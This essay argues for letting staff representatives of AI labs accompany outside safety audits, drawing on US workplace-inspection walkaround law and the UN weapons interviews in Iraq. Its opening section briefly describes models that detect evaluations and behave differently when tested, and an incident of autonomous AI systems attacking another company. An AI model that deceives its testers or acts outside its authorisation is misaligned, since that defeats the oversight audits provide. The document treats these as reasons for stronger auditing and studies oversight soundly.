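# Letting AI lab staff accompany outside safety audits: the workplace inspection model and its confidentiality limits

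## Outside safety audits of AI labs and the case for staff taking part

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In an outside safety audit, people who do not work for the lab examine its models, how it trains and uses them, and whether its safety claims are true. Such audits are new, and most so far have been voluntary, on terms the lab helped to write.

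Workplace inspections are much older than outside safety audits of AI labs. In the United States, workplace safety law lets employees choose a representative to accompany the government inspector around a site. Staff at AI labs have no such right when an outside auditor examines the company's models. Whether they should depends on how much auditors miss without them and what could go wrong if they took part.

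### What an audit examines

The fullest definition of an audit comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper by more than forty people from auditing groups, universities and think tanks. It divides an audit into verification and evaluation. In verification, an outsider checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. In evaluation, the outsider measures the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish. Several of the contributors work at organisations that assess AI labs, and the paper openly describes what auditing should become, which goes well beyond current practice.

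The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse of a system (for cyberattacks, say), behaviour the developer never intended, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company. The authors argue that risk comes from software, hardware and governance together, so someone who tests one model in isolation can easily reach the wrong conclusion about the firm. Their list of what auditors need therefore includes access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of how the company makes safety decisions, as well as interviews with staff.

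A fairly small group of organisations does this work. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, another nonprofit, studies model behaviour more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The companies tend to call all these organisations "evaluators" or "assessors", but this section calls them "outside auditors". Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has yet settled what a rigorous audit has to include.

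Testing a finished model is a much smaller job, and until recently it was often all that outsiders got to do. Shortly before release, the lab would give them the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that it was about to sell, and they would test it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise while the lab is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The paper's main example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have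 caught it.

Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model that had this ability and could also deceive might look harmless in tests and act differently afterwards. Transluce has measured a milder, related problem. Its researchers kept the tasks the same, varied who the model thought it was talking to, and found somewhat more cautious answers when the supposed user worked at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

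Auditors have begun to examine more than finished products. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes a more limited role for outsiders, who can confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or add expertise that the company lacks. The Forum's guidance expressly does not cover broader auditing.

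Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They want the most advanced labs to reach AAL-2 soon, which calls for more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

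The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the most relevant to staff participation. This is not the paper's own framing, but an auditor who wants to rely less on management's statements needs someone else who knows enough to contradict them.

### Why auditors depend on the lab

Outside auditors start out knowing far less about a system than the people who built it. Apollo Research says developers have more context on their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise says internal teams know their systems deeply.

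Documents close only part of this gap. The Forum concedes that a reviewer working from documentation sees how a safeguard was designed to work but may learn little about how it runs in practice. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. That is surely too strong as a general rule, since auditors can use a training log to settle questions that no employee could answer from memory, although someone has to know which log to open.

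The problem gets worse when the company's claims are vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of their systems is too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing evidence by forming a hypothesis about what might be going wrong and then finding ways to check it. Cotra did this kind of work herself on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. An investigator who works this way depends even more on good leads than one who checks a list of claims.

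In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives the usual reasons for not publishing everything for the world to check. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An auditor can instead see the material in confidence and publish conclusions, with as much of the evidence as the lab will allow.

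A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which the auditor promises not to pass on what the lab reveals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that labs could share the most sensitive material with only part of the audit team, on site, under an especially strict agreement. Auditors also have internal rules, and *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

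A redaction right is a company's contractual power to have non-public information removed from an auditor's report. Anthropic had this right over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had used it.

An embedded assessor is an outside auditor who works inside the lab for weeks or months, on its premises or its systems. The idea became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive pledged it in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who sometimes sit among a bank's employees. His phrase "employee-like access" means nearly the same access to internal systems and people as the lab's own staff have. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to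 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An auditor can be embedded without having employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises with access not comparable to an employee's. The terms may not let an embedded auditor approach staff freely to ask questions.

These audits depend on the lab's consent. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can shape the timing and scope of an audit and the publication of its results. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. The bank supervisor in Amodei's comparison, by contrast, has a legal mandate. AI evaluators may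 eventually get one too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the principles that Amodei has since proposed for legislation. For now, an auditor who annoys the company can lose the work, and gets information largely from people the company pays.

### The proposal and its four premises

The proposal would give a representative chosen by the lab's staff the right to accompany the outside auditor during the audit. The representative could point the auditor to evidence and correct what management says during its conversations with the auditor. The auditor would still decide what to investigate and what to conclude.

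Suppose an auditor asks whether the company monitors all of its internal AI agents, and a manager answers, perhaps sincerely, that it does. The staff representative knows that one research team runs its agents on a separate cluster, where monitoring has been off since a software update. The representative tells the auditor this and names the configuration file, so the auditor can check the claim directly. Without the representative, the auditor might have written down "yes" and moved on.

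No one appears to have published a proposal for exactly this right at AI labs. Anyone who wants to make the case has to assemble it from what happens in other workplaces and from the first embedded audits, and some of the steps will be inference. The argument needs four premises:

1. Staff know relevant things that auditors would otherwise miss.
2. Accompaniment brings that knowledge out better than existing channels do.
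3. A lab can allow it without harmful leaks.
4. The law, or a contract, can protect the people who take part.

The sections that follow test each of these.

Some evidence suggests that lab staff know things outside auditors would miss. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of lab employees, "They tell you what you're missing." Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside labs on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. A team member would know about that pressure, but a test log might never record it. However, in a large company, a representative from one team may have no idea what another is doing, and an auditor with good access to the systems may already see most of what matters.

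The claim about existing channels is harder to judge because it is a comparison. Auditors can already interview staff in private. An embedded assessor can learn things over lunch, although Chiodo worries that auditors who drink with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise the company. An employee who is alarmed enough can blow the whistle. A representative, however, hears management's account as it is given and can respond before the auditor relies on it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, and the right to accompany auditors would give staff a similar chance earlier. It could also backfire, because some people will tell an auditor things in private that they would never say in front of a colleague, even one they voted for.

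The staff representative would normally be an employee who already has a duty of confidentiality, but this reduces the risk of leaks less than it might seem. If the lab keeps secrets from its own staff, a representative who follows the auditor everywhere will enter rooms that their job would never take them into. If staff could choose someone from outside the company, the lab would have to trust one more outsider. An auditor who works for several labs also has confidential knowledge about all of them, so secrets could leak through the auditor's questions as well as the lab's answers.

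Representatives need protection because they can't stay anonymous, as a whistleblower may hope to, when they contradict a manager in front of an auditor. The obvious danger is dismissal, but a representative might also be passed over for interesting projects some months later, and it would be much harder to prove that this was retaliation.

Some of these premises matter more than others. If staff know nothing that auditors don't, a staff representative has no purpose. If they do know such things but private interviews would reveal them just as well, a lab should arrange more interviews instead of including a representative. If leaks are a problem, the right to take part might only need to be narrowed, since the representative could skip the most sensitive sessions. If representatives aren't protected, the audit could be worse than one without them, because a frightened representative would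 say nothing in meetings and readers of the report might take that silence for agreement.

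## The right to accompany inspectors in US workplace safety law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is the main US law on workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, enforces it by sending inspectors to worksites. Section 8(e) of the Act creates the right to accompany these inspectors, which lawyers call the "walkaround" right.

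Section 8(e) gives a representative authorised by the employees the right to join the inspection. This person need not be a union official. In a unionised plant, the representative is often a union officer or someone from the plant's safety committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection Suit* (2025). But the section doesn't mention unions, and it applies equally to a workplace that has never had one.

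### The two sentences of section 8(e)

OSHA's *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping* has the full text of the provision. The right is "subject to regulations issued by the Secretary" of Labor. Because Congress left the details to the department, most later disputes concern a regulation, 29 CFR 1903.8, and few concern the Act itself.

The inspector must give "a representative of the employer and a representative authorized by his employees" the same opportunity to come along, though neither has to take it. The employees' representative needs the employees' authorisation, but the clause sets no other condition, such as being on the payroll, and that omission became important in court decades later.

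The right applies during "the physical inspection of any workplace", which is when an inspector walks through the building, looks at the machines and measures the air. The clause does not include meetings or paperwork.

Both representatives are there "for the purpose of aiding such inspection". Under a separate rule for inspections inside federal agencies, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, accompaniment is also meant to give the representatives more detailed knowledge of the hazards. A private-sector workers' representative may also learn something useful, but the legal justification for their presence is only that it helps the inspector do a better job.

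Where employees have no authorised representative, the second sentence requires the inspector to consult "a reasonable number of employees" about health and safety, though the Act sets no figure. The inspector therefore can't lawfully hear only from management, but consultation gives workers less than accompaniment does. The inspector decides whom to ask, and an employee questioned at their workbench doesn't hear what the manager tells the inspector elsewhere.

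### An inspection from start to finish

An inspector shows credentials and asks to enter the site. The Act authorises entry "without delay", but employers can refuse, and the inspector then needs a warrant. Once inside, the inspector holds an opening conference to explain why OSHA is there, what the inspection will cover and which records it needs. OSHA's policy is to include the employees' representative, meeting with management and the representative separately if either objects to a joint conference. The Act doesn't require this, because section 8(e) guarantees the representative a place only on the physical inspection.

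The inspector also has to find out who the representatives are. OSHA tells inspectors to determine whether the workers have a representative and to make sure that person can take part, according to a summary of its guidance by AGC (2024), an association of building contractors. This is easy where there is a recognised union. Elsewhere, two people may both say that their colleagues chose them, or a manager may say that the workers chose no one. Under the regulation's general rules on accompaniment (reproduced by FindLaw), the inspector settles all such disputes on the spot. An inspector who can't tell with reasonable certainty who the representative is consults a reasonable number of employees instead.

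During the walkaround that follows, the inspector may take photographs and samples and question people, in private if necessary. The representative can point out hazards, explain how the crew runs a machine when no one is visiting, or mention that someone put a missing guard back on that morning. These comments don't bind the inspector, who may notice the guard unaided, but someone who was there the day before can better recognize what has changed.

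The regulation allows a different representative to accompany the inspector in each phase of the inspection, provided that this does not interfere with it. This helps at big sites, which are hard for one representative to cover. An electrician could accompany the inspector in the switch room, for example, and a process operator at the tanks. The inspector may also allow additional representatives of the employer or the employees if they would further aid the inspection. The same arrangement would suit a large AI lab.

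The inspector can exclude anyone whose conduct interferes with "a fair and orderly inspection", whether they represent management or the workers. Because the test is about conduct, a worker should not be excluded for contradicting a manager, though shouting the manager down would probably be grounds for exclusion. Narrower rules apply in areas that contain trade secrets, and only people authorised to see classified government information may enter areas that hold it.

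The inspection ends with a closing conference, where the inspector describes any apparent violations and the employer can respond. OSHA again includes the employees' representative, either jointly with the employer or separately. OSHA then decides whether to issue a citation, the formal notice that an employer has broken the rules.

### Who pays for the representative's time

Section 8(e) has no provision on pay. In *Leone v. Mobil Oil* (1975), employees claimed wages for the hours they had spent accompanying an inspector. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that neither the 1970 Act nor the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, required Mobil to pay them. OSHA tried to get around this ruling in 1977 by treating a refusal to pay as unlawful discrimination, but the same court struck down the policy in 1980 because the agency had not first asked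 for public comment. Employers may still choose to pay, and unions can bargain for it.

Section 103(f) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 begins in almost the same words as section 8(e) but gives miners more rights. A miners' representative who works for the mine operator must "suffer no loss of pay" while taking part in the inspection. The representative may also participate in conferences at the mine before and after the inspection, a right that in mining comes from the statute rather than the inspectorate's policy. If the inspector thinks more people would help, each side may bring the same number of extra representatives, but only one of the miners' representatives is entitled to be paid.

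The mining rule is the better model. If helping an inspector means losing half a day's wages, every hourly worker on the shift has a good reason to let someone else do it. Most AI lab staff are on salaries, so docked wages would matter less, but they would still need time to help, and a researcher with a deadline may not have it.

### Can the representative be an outsider?

OSHA's original 1971 regulation stated that the employees' representative "shall be an employee(s) of the employer". It made an exception for a third party, such as a safety engineer or an industrial hygienist (a specialist in workplace exposures like dust and solvents), if the inspector found good cause why this person was "reasonably necessary" to an effective and thorough inspection. That wording stayed in place for more than fifty years, but OSHA changed its interpretation of it.

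OSHA's *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process* (2024) recounts that in 2003 a boilermakers' union official asked whether someone who had filed a complaint for one worker could join the inspection at a workplace with no union. OSHA replied that the rules did not provide for this. OSHA's *Whether workers at a workplace without a collective bargaining agreement may authorize* (2013) is a letter to Steve Sallman, a safety specialist at the United Steelworkers, who had asked whether workers without a union contract could choose someone from a union or a community group to represent them. OSHA agreed that they could, and withdrew the 2003 letter because it had caused confusion. It now interpreted "reasonably necessary" to mean that the person would make a positive contribution, for example by knowing similar plants or speaking the workers' language.

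OSHA's field manual later gave another reason, that some workers may be unable or unwilling to tell an inspector what they know unless an outsider they trust is present. This argument concerns what workers will say, so it has little to do with the representative's own expertise.

Accounts of what happened next differ, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) gives the employers' version. In October 2013 an inspector came to a non-union site of a Texas cleaning company, Professional Janitorial Services, with three people from the Service Employees International Union. The company objected but had to let them in. The same group visited a second site that day and a third in November, and two other union representatives came to a fourth in February 2014. According to the employers, none of the five appeared to have any specialised safety training,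 and nobody tried to explain why they were needed at the inspections.

In September 2016 the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, sued over the Sallman letter. A federal judge in Texas concluded in February 2017 that the letter "flatly contradicts" the 1971 regulation, which OSHA could not change without notice and public comment. But the judge found that OSHA's view was a "persuasive and valid construction of the Act", since section 8(e) requires only that employees authorise the representative. OSHA withdrew the letter that April, and the challengers dropped the case two days later (OSHA Law Blog, 2017).

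### The 2024 rule

The agency then followed the proper rulemaking procedure. It proposed a new regulation in August 2023, took comments, and published the final version on 1 April 2024, with effect from 31 May. The rule makes two changes. It allows the employees' representative to be either an employee or a third party, and it no longer ties the reasons for admitting a third party to the two old examples of engineers and hygienists. Relevant knowledge, skills or experience with the hazards in that workplace or similar ones can be enough, as can language or communication skills.

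The "reasonably necessary" test still applies. A third party may accompany the inspector only if the inspector judges that there is good cause, even if employees want one there. An employee chosen by the workers does not have to pass this test.

Supporters of the rule had non-union workplaces in mind. FarmSTAND's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), filed for worker organisations, argues that employees at such sites suffer more injuries and deaths, more often face language and literacy barriers, and are vulnerable to retaliation over race or immigration status. They also lack a union to explain how an inspection works, so an employee at a small poultry plant, for example, may never have heard of section 8(e). Union members can get help from guides such as the United Steelworkers' *OSHA Inspections Toolkit* (2025), which explains how to use inspections to reduce hazards.

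### The employers' case against it

The Chamber of Commerce and eleven other business groups sued in a federal court in Waco, Texas, in May 2024. They argue that the statute gives a right to "a" single representative and tells the inspector to consult employees where there is none. If any two workers can name a union organiser, they argue, the duty to consult serves no purpose. They add that another part of the Act already lets OSHA pay for experts and consultants when an inspector needs them.

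OSHA's main reply is that employees must authorise the representative, and that section 8(e) does not specify who the representative must work for. The Texas judge had read the section the same way in 2017. OSHA's argument seems stronger on this point. The complaint about numbers is also weaker than it looks, since inspectors could already admit additional representatives before 2024. The employers are more convincing on the "positive contribution" standard. It is a weak test because it treats contributing something to an inspection as equal to being reasonably necessary to it, and many people could do the first without meeting the second.

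The employers' property argument rests on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms. The Court held that the regulation took the owners' right to keep people out, which is part of their property, so the state owed compensation. The employers say the walkaround rule does the same. In OSHA's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss or, in the Alternative, for Summary Judgment* (2024), the government denied that the rule takes anyone's property and argued that the groups had no standing to sue. *Cedar Point* also helps the government, because the Court wrote that health and safety inspections will generally not count as takings. It remains unclear whether that covers a private person who comes in with the inspector. Todd Logsdon, a lawyer for employers, told Bloomberg Government that the constitutional problem is being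 forced to admit "somebody into their facility who's not with the government".

Much of the anger at the rule is about union organising. The Chamber sees the rule as a way to get unions into non-union workplaces using safety as a pretext, and the visits to the Texas cleaning company suggest that this worry has some basis. OSHA answers that the representative is there to aid the inspection and that the inspector can remove anyone who disrupts it. That power deals with someone who hands out membership cards on the factory floor, but it does much less about a helpful, polite representative whom the workers remember when a union vote comes up a year later. The same issue has existed in mining for decades. In 1994, in *Kerr-McGee Coal v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission*, the appeals court in Washington accepted that workers at a non-union mine could name a union as their representative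 under the Mine Act.

OSHA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also disagree widely on cost. OSHA estimated about $5 per establishment for reading up on the rule. The Chamber lists protective equipment, training, legal advice, insurance and the protection of confidential information. Some of these costs would be real for a firm where an inspector arrives with three outsiders, but most firms will not be in that position. According to the complaint itself, the rule covers 7.9 million establishments and there were about 34,000 inspections in the 2023 financial year, so fewer than one in 200 establishments would see an inspector, accompanied or not, in a given year.

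### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The 2024 rule is still in force, and the Texas case appears to be undecided. Both sides asked the judge to rule without a trial, and the government filed its last argument, OSHA's *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024), that October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the case as pending in July 2026, and there is no sign of a ruling since.

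The rule and its guidance were still on OSHA's website in June 2026, although many people had expected the Trump administration to repeal the rule. The National Association of Manufacturers asked the administration to do so in April 2025, when the acting head of OSHA was a former employee of the association. OSHA's regulatory agenda that autumn included no plans for the rule, according to Fisher Phillips' *Japan October 2025 Bundle* (2025), a law firm's notes for employers.

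Perhaps nobody has hurried because so little is happening. The law firm Sidley Austin's *Walk Like a CSHO* (2026) reported "little to no use" of the revised rule by federal inspectors. Carmen Martino, an OSHA expert at Rutgers University, had predicted something like this, telling Bloomberg Government that the inspector still decides and that inspectors "are people who understand politics". A right that depends on an official's judgment can disappear in practice without any change to the text.

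An appeal from Waco would go to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In July 2026 that court ruled that OSHA had no authority to make employers record work-related mental illnesses (Haynes Boone, 2026). The case concerned a different part of section 8, so it doesn't settle the law on walkarounds, but it shows judges there reading OSHA's powers narrowly. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026), the government has since asked the court to limit its decision to the one employer involved and leave the rule standing. The government argues that a direct challenge to a rule must start in a district court, as the Chamber's did.

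Section 8(e) would remain in force even if the employers won completely. They accept that workers may authorise an employee to accompany the inspector, but dispute whether workers may authorise someone who is not an employee.

Some states run their own workplace inspectorates under plans that OSHA approves, and their rules must be at least as effective as the federal ones. Michigan and Kentucky have adopted versions of the 2024 rule. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Employer Representative and Representative Authorized by Employees During Workplace Inspections* (2026) shows that California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, was still consulting on a draft in July 2026. The state's Labor Code already gives employees' representatives the right to accompany an inspector, so staff at the two labs have this right when an inspector checks the wiring, but not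 when METR evaluates a model.

According to National Law Review's *Cal/OSHA Opens Comment Period on Proposed Modifications to ‘Walkaround Rule’* (2026), California's inspectorate acknowledges that more employers may refuse to let inspectors in if they object to the employees' representative. It says the new rule would give it stronger grounds for a warrant that also covers the representative. An outside auditor at an AI lab is there by consent and could not use a warrant to enter if the lab refused.

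### What the right does not include

The representative cannot start an inspection. Under section 8(f), employees have a separate right to request one by giving OSHA signed written notice of an imminent danger or a suspected violation that threatens physical harm. OSHA must inspect if it finds reasonable grounds, and explain why in writing if it doesn't. Anyone who signs can ask OSHA to keep their name from the employer.

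The representative also cannot direct the inspection once it begins. The inspector chooses the route and the questions, and may hear a warning about one area and decide to inspect another. California's draft is stricter and would let inspectors limit how representatives interact with each other and with other employees.

Section 8(e) gives a representative who accompanies an inspector no right to read the employer's documents, such as maintenance logs that the inspector takes away. Employers must make their safety records available to the government, and the Act separately gives employees access to certain records, such as those of their own exposure to toxic materials. The lack of document access under Section 8(e) would be a severe limit in an AI audit, where much of the evidence is in files.

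OSHA decides the findings, and employees and their representatives have no vote. But before or during the inspection, they can notify the inspector in writing of a violation they believe exists. If the inspector issues no citation for it, they can ask for an informal review, and OSHA must give them its reasons in writing.

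## How accompanying differs from interviews, company escorts and whistleblowing

A US workplace inspector can find out what workers know in several ways, including touring the site with their representative. Section 8(a)(2) of the Act, as published by OSHA, lets the inspector "question privately" any employer, owner, operator, agent or employee. The regulation on inspectors' powers, reproduced by FindLaw, lists private questioning separately from inspecting the site and reviewing records. The representative's right under section 8(e) applies only to inspecting the site, so the inspector can ask the representative to wait outside while talking to a worker alone.

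Four arrangements at an AI lab could each be described as letting the auditor hear from staff. In accompaniment, staff choose a person to be present while the auditor works. In a private interview, the auditor questions an employee with nobody else from the company listening. With a company escort, management chooses a person to stay with the auditor. In whistleblowing, an employee decides alone to report a concern to someone who may be able to act on it.

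| Channel | Who chooses the person? | Who is listening? | What can the person see? | Does the employer know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | The staff | The auditor, and often management | Whatever the auditor sees in the sessions they share | Yes |
| Private interview | The auditor | Only the auditor | Their own work | Often knows who talked, but not what they said |
| Company escort | Management | The escort, who hears both the auditor and the staff | Whatever the auditor sees | Yes, through the escort |
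| Whistleblowing | The employee | Whoever receives the report | Their own work | Perhaps not |

Even when an interview is private, colleagues notice who spends an hour in a meeting room with an inspector. OSHA's field manual tells inspectors to interview non-managers in private whatever the employer prefers, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2025), a compliance publisher. Section 8(a)(2) of the OSH Act also allows private interviews with managers, so an inspector can hear management's side without the workers' representative present. If someone refuses to talk, section 8(b) lets the government require testimony under oath and go to court to enforce it. An outside auditor at an AI lab has no such power and can question only people the lab makes available who agree to talk.

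In a US workplace inspection, the employer's representative escorts the inspector. An AI lab may not need to escort auditors, because it can set up its own machines to record which files they open. Transluce's staff at OpenAI, for example, will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides.

Whistleblowing is the channel the employer is least likely to know about. Workers who ask OSHA for an inspection can keep their names from the employer, but it still gets a copy of their complaint by the time the inspector arrives, and in a team of five the details may be enough to identify who wrote it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* offers staff an anonymous line, open day and night since April 2024, and the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. The policy also confirms the right of staff to report to government agencies,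 but METR and Transluce are not government agencies, so an employee who wants to tell them something can't rely on that part of the policy.

### Hearing what management tells the auditor

Only the staff representative and the company escort regularly hear what management tells the auditor, and the escort works for management.

Suppose a manager tells an auditor that the safety team reads every transcript flagged by the monitoring software. The auditor later asks an engineer in private whether the team reads flagged transcripts, and the engineer truthfully says yes. A potential whistleblower on the team doesn't know about the manager's claim, so they have no reason to correct it. A staff representative in the meeting would notice the word "every", remember that the team closed several thousand unread transcripts in August, and say so while the manager was still there to answer. The manager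 may have a good explanation, such as that the transcripts were duplicates, and the auditor would hear that too.

An auditor can get much of this benefit without a representative by repeating management's claims in private interviews and asking whether they are true. But the auditor has to choose someone who knows, and has to notice that "every" is the word to ask about. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, in which the UN weapons inspectors for Iraq reviewed their own work, reports that inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, without success. UNMOVIC concluded that interviewers need a thorough knowledge of the subject and a plan for who will ask what. A representative can supply some of that knowledge when it is needed.

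The drawback is that the representative has to contradict a manager in public, from memory, and may be wrong. The representative could instead listen to the briefing and then meet the auditor alone. The auditor would lose the manager's immediate reply, but a nervous representative may not speak up without such a meeting.

### Representatives who don't represent

A "representative" picked by management is a company escort, because a manager who dislikes what that person tells the auditor can send someone else next time. This is true even if the person is honest and well informed. The head of a safety team, for example, could easily know more about gaps in monitoring than anyone the staff would elect. To tell a staff representative from an escort, it helps to check who can replace them as well as who appointed them.

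Vetting makes it harder to judge whether staff are choosing their own representatives. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab would probably want to vet staff representatives too, since they would see material outside their own jobs. The staff are still choosing if the lab can reject someone only on stated grounds of this kind, but a lab that doesn't have to give a reason can keep rejecting people until the staff put forward someone it likes.

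Even a representative the staff chose can keep a colleague from speaking openly. An engineer may not want to admit a mistake in front of a respected senior researcher, or may suspect that the representative gossips. The sensible rule is the one in the Act, which keeps private questioning separate from accompaniment. But OSHA has argued that some workers will talk only if someone they trust is there, so an employee should be able to ask for the representative to stay, though the representative shouldn't be able to insist on it.

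### The Iraqi scientists

UN inspectors in Iraq faced most of these problems between November 2002 and March 2003. UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, was looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials known as minders went with the inspectors. *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) reported that there were often as many as five minders per inspector until Iraq agreed in January to about one each. The minders were escorts, since the government under inspection chose them.

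Blix had seen the effect of this on earlier inspections. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, he said in November 2002 that most past interviews had gone rather well, but that Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated quite a number of interviewees. That month the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to hold interviews in private, wherever and however they chose, including outside Iraq.

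The new right had produced no private interviews by 28 January 2003, although UNMOVIC had asked 16 people, according to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2003). The last two had insisted on having a witness. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, suggested that interviewees might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. A minder could intimidate a scientist but could also provide that evidence.

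An AI researcher has far less to fear than an Iraqi weapons scientist, but could also want to be able to show that they weren't the source of a disclosure. If only three people have spoken to the auditor alone and the auditor then asks about an obscure gap in monitoring, management will suspect those three. Private interviews are safer for everyone when the auditor holds many, including with people who have nothing to report.

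Iraq presented the minders' presence as harmless. Its foreign ministry said, in a statement carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that an expert at a factory in Mosul had answered every question in a meeting lasting two hours and 40 minutes, with an Iraqi monitoring official present. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what the expert would have added if the official had not been there.

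Under growing pressure, some scientists began to accept interviews on the inspectors' terms. Three did so shortly before talks in Baghdad on 8 and 9 February, and Blix found the interviews informative. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes later sessions without an Iraqi witness, lasting two and a half to four hours. Blix (2003) told the Security Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that by 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for such interviews and ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. He still thought it difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq, and planned to request interviews abroad.

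The IAEA's experience was similar, although it learned more from imperfect interviews. It interviewed 17 people, who at first refused to meet without an Iraqi observer and later agreed to come alone if the conversation was taped. Only two accepted an interview with neither an observer nor a tape. Most of the 17 interviews were a significant help in understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities, according to the agency's report as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. Inspectors can still learn how a machine works or who ran a project when someone is listening in, but such an interview is a poor way to find out whether the interviewee's superiors are lying.

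Blix thought interviews would be most credible with no third party and no tape recorder. That would exclude a staff representative as well as a minder, which is another reason for representatives to stay out of private interviews unless the employee wants them there.

The minders may also have hurt Iraq. The CIA-backed Duelfer report of 2004 found that Iraq's banned weapons capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*. So many of the denials scientists gave in front of officials were probably true, but inspectors had no good way to tell. The minders were only part of the reason, because Iraq had also given false information for years and destroyed weapons and records without supervision. UNMOVIC later judged that much of what Iraq declared after 1995 was accurate. One exception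 emerged only in 2004, when Iraqi scientists admitted they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a site Iraq had never declared. An honest lab benefits from keeping its managers out of interviews, because readers of the audit will give it little credit for reassuring answers given in front of a manager.

### A walkaround without a shop floor

Read literally, a right to join "the physical inspection" would let a representative at an AI lab see the offices and, if the lab runs its own data centre, the computers there, but most of the evidence is elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what its assessors may receive, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with researchers. Transluce will also review transcripts of earlier training and test runs,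 and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

Section 8(c)(3) of the Act is a better guide. It requires regulations that let employees or their representatives observe the monitoring of toxic substances at work and see the resulting records. A worker who watches a technician place an air sampler can object that it is next to an open window. The equivalent at a lab would be a right for staff to be present when the auditor hears management's account and decides what to measure.

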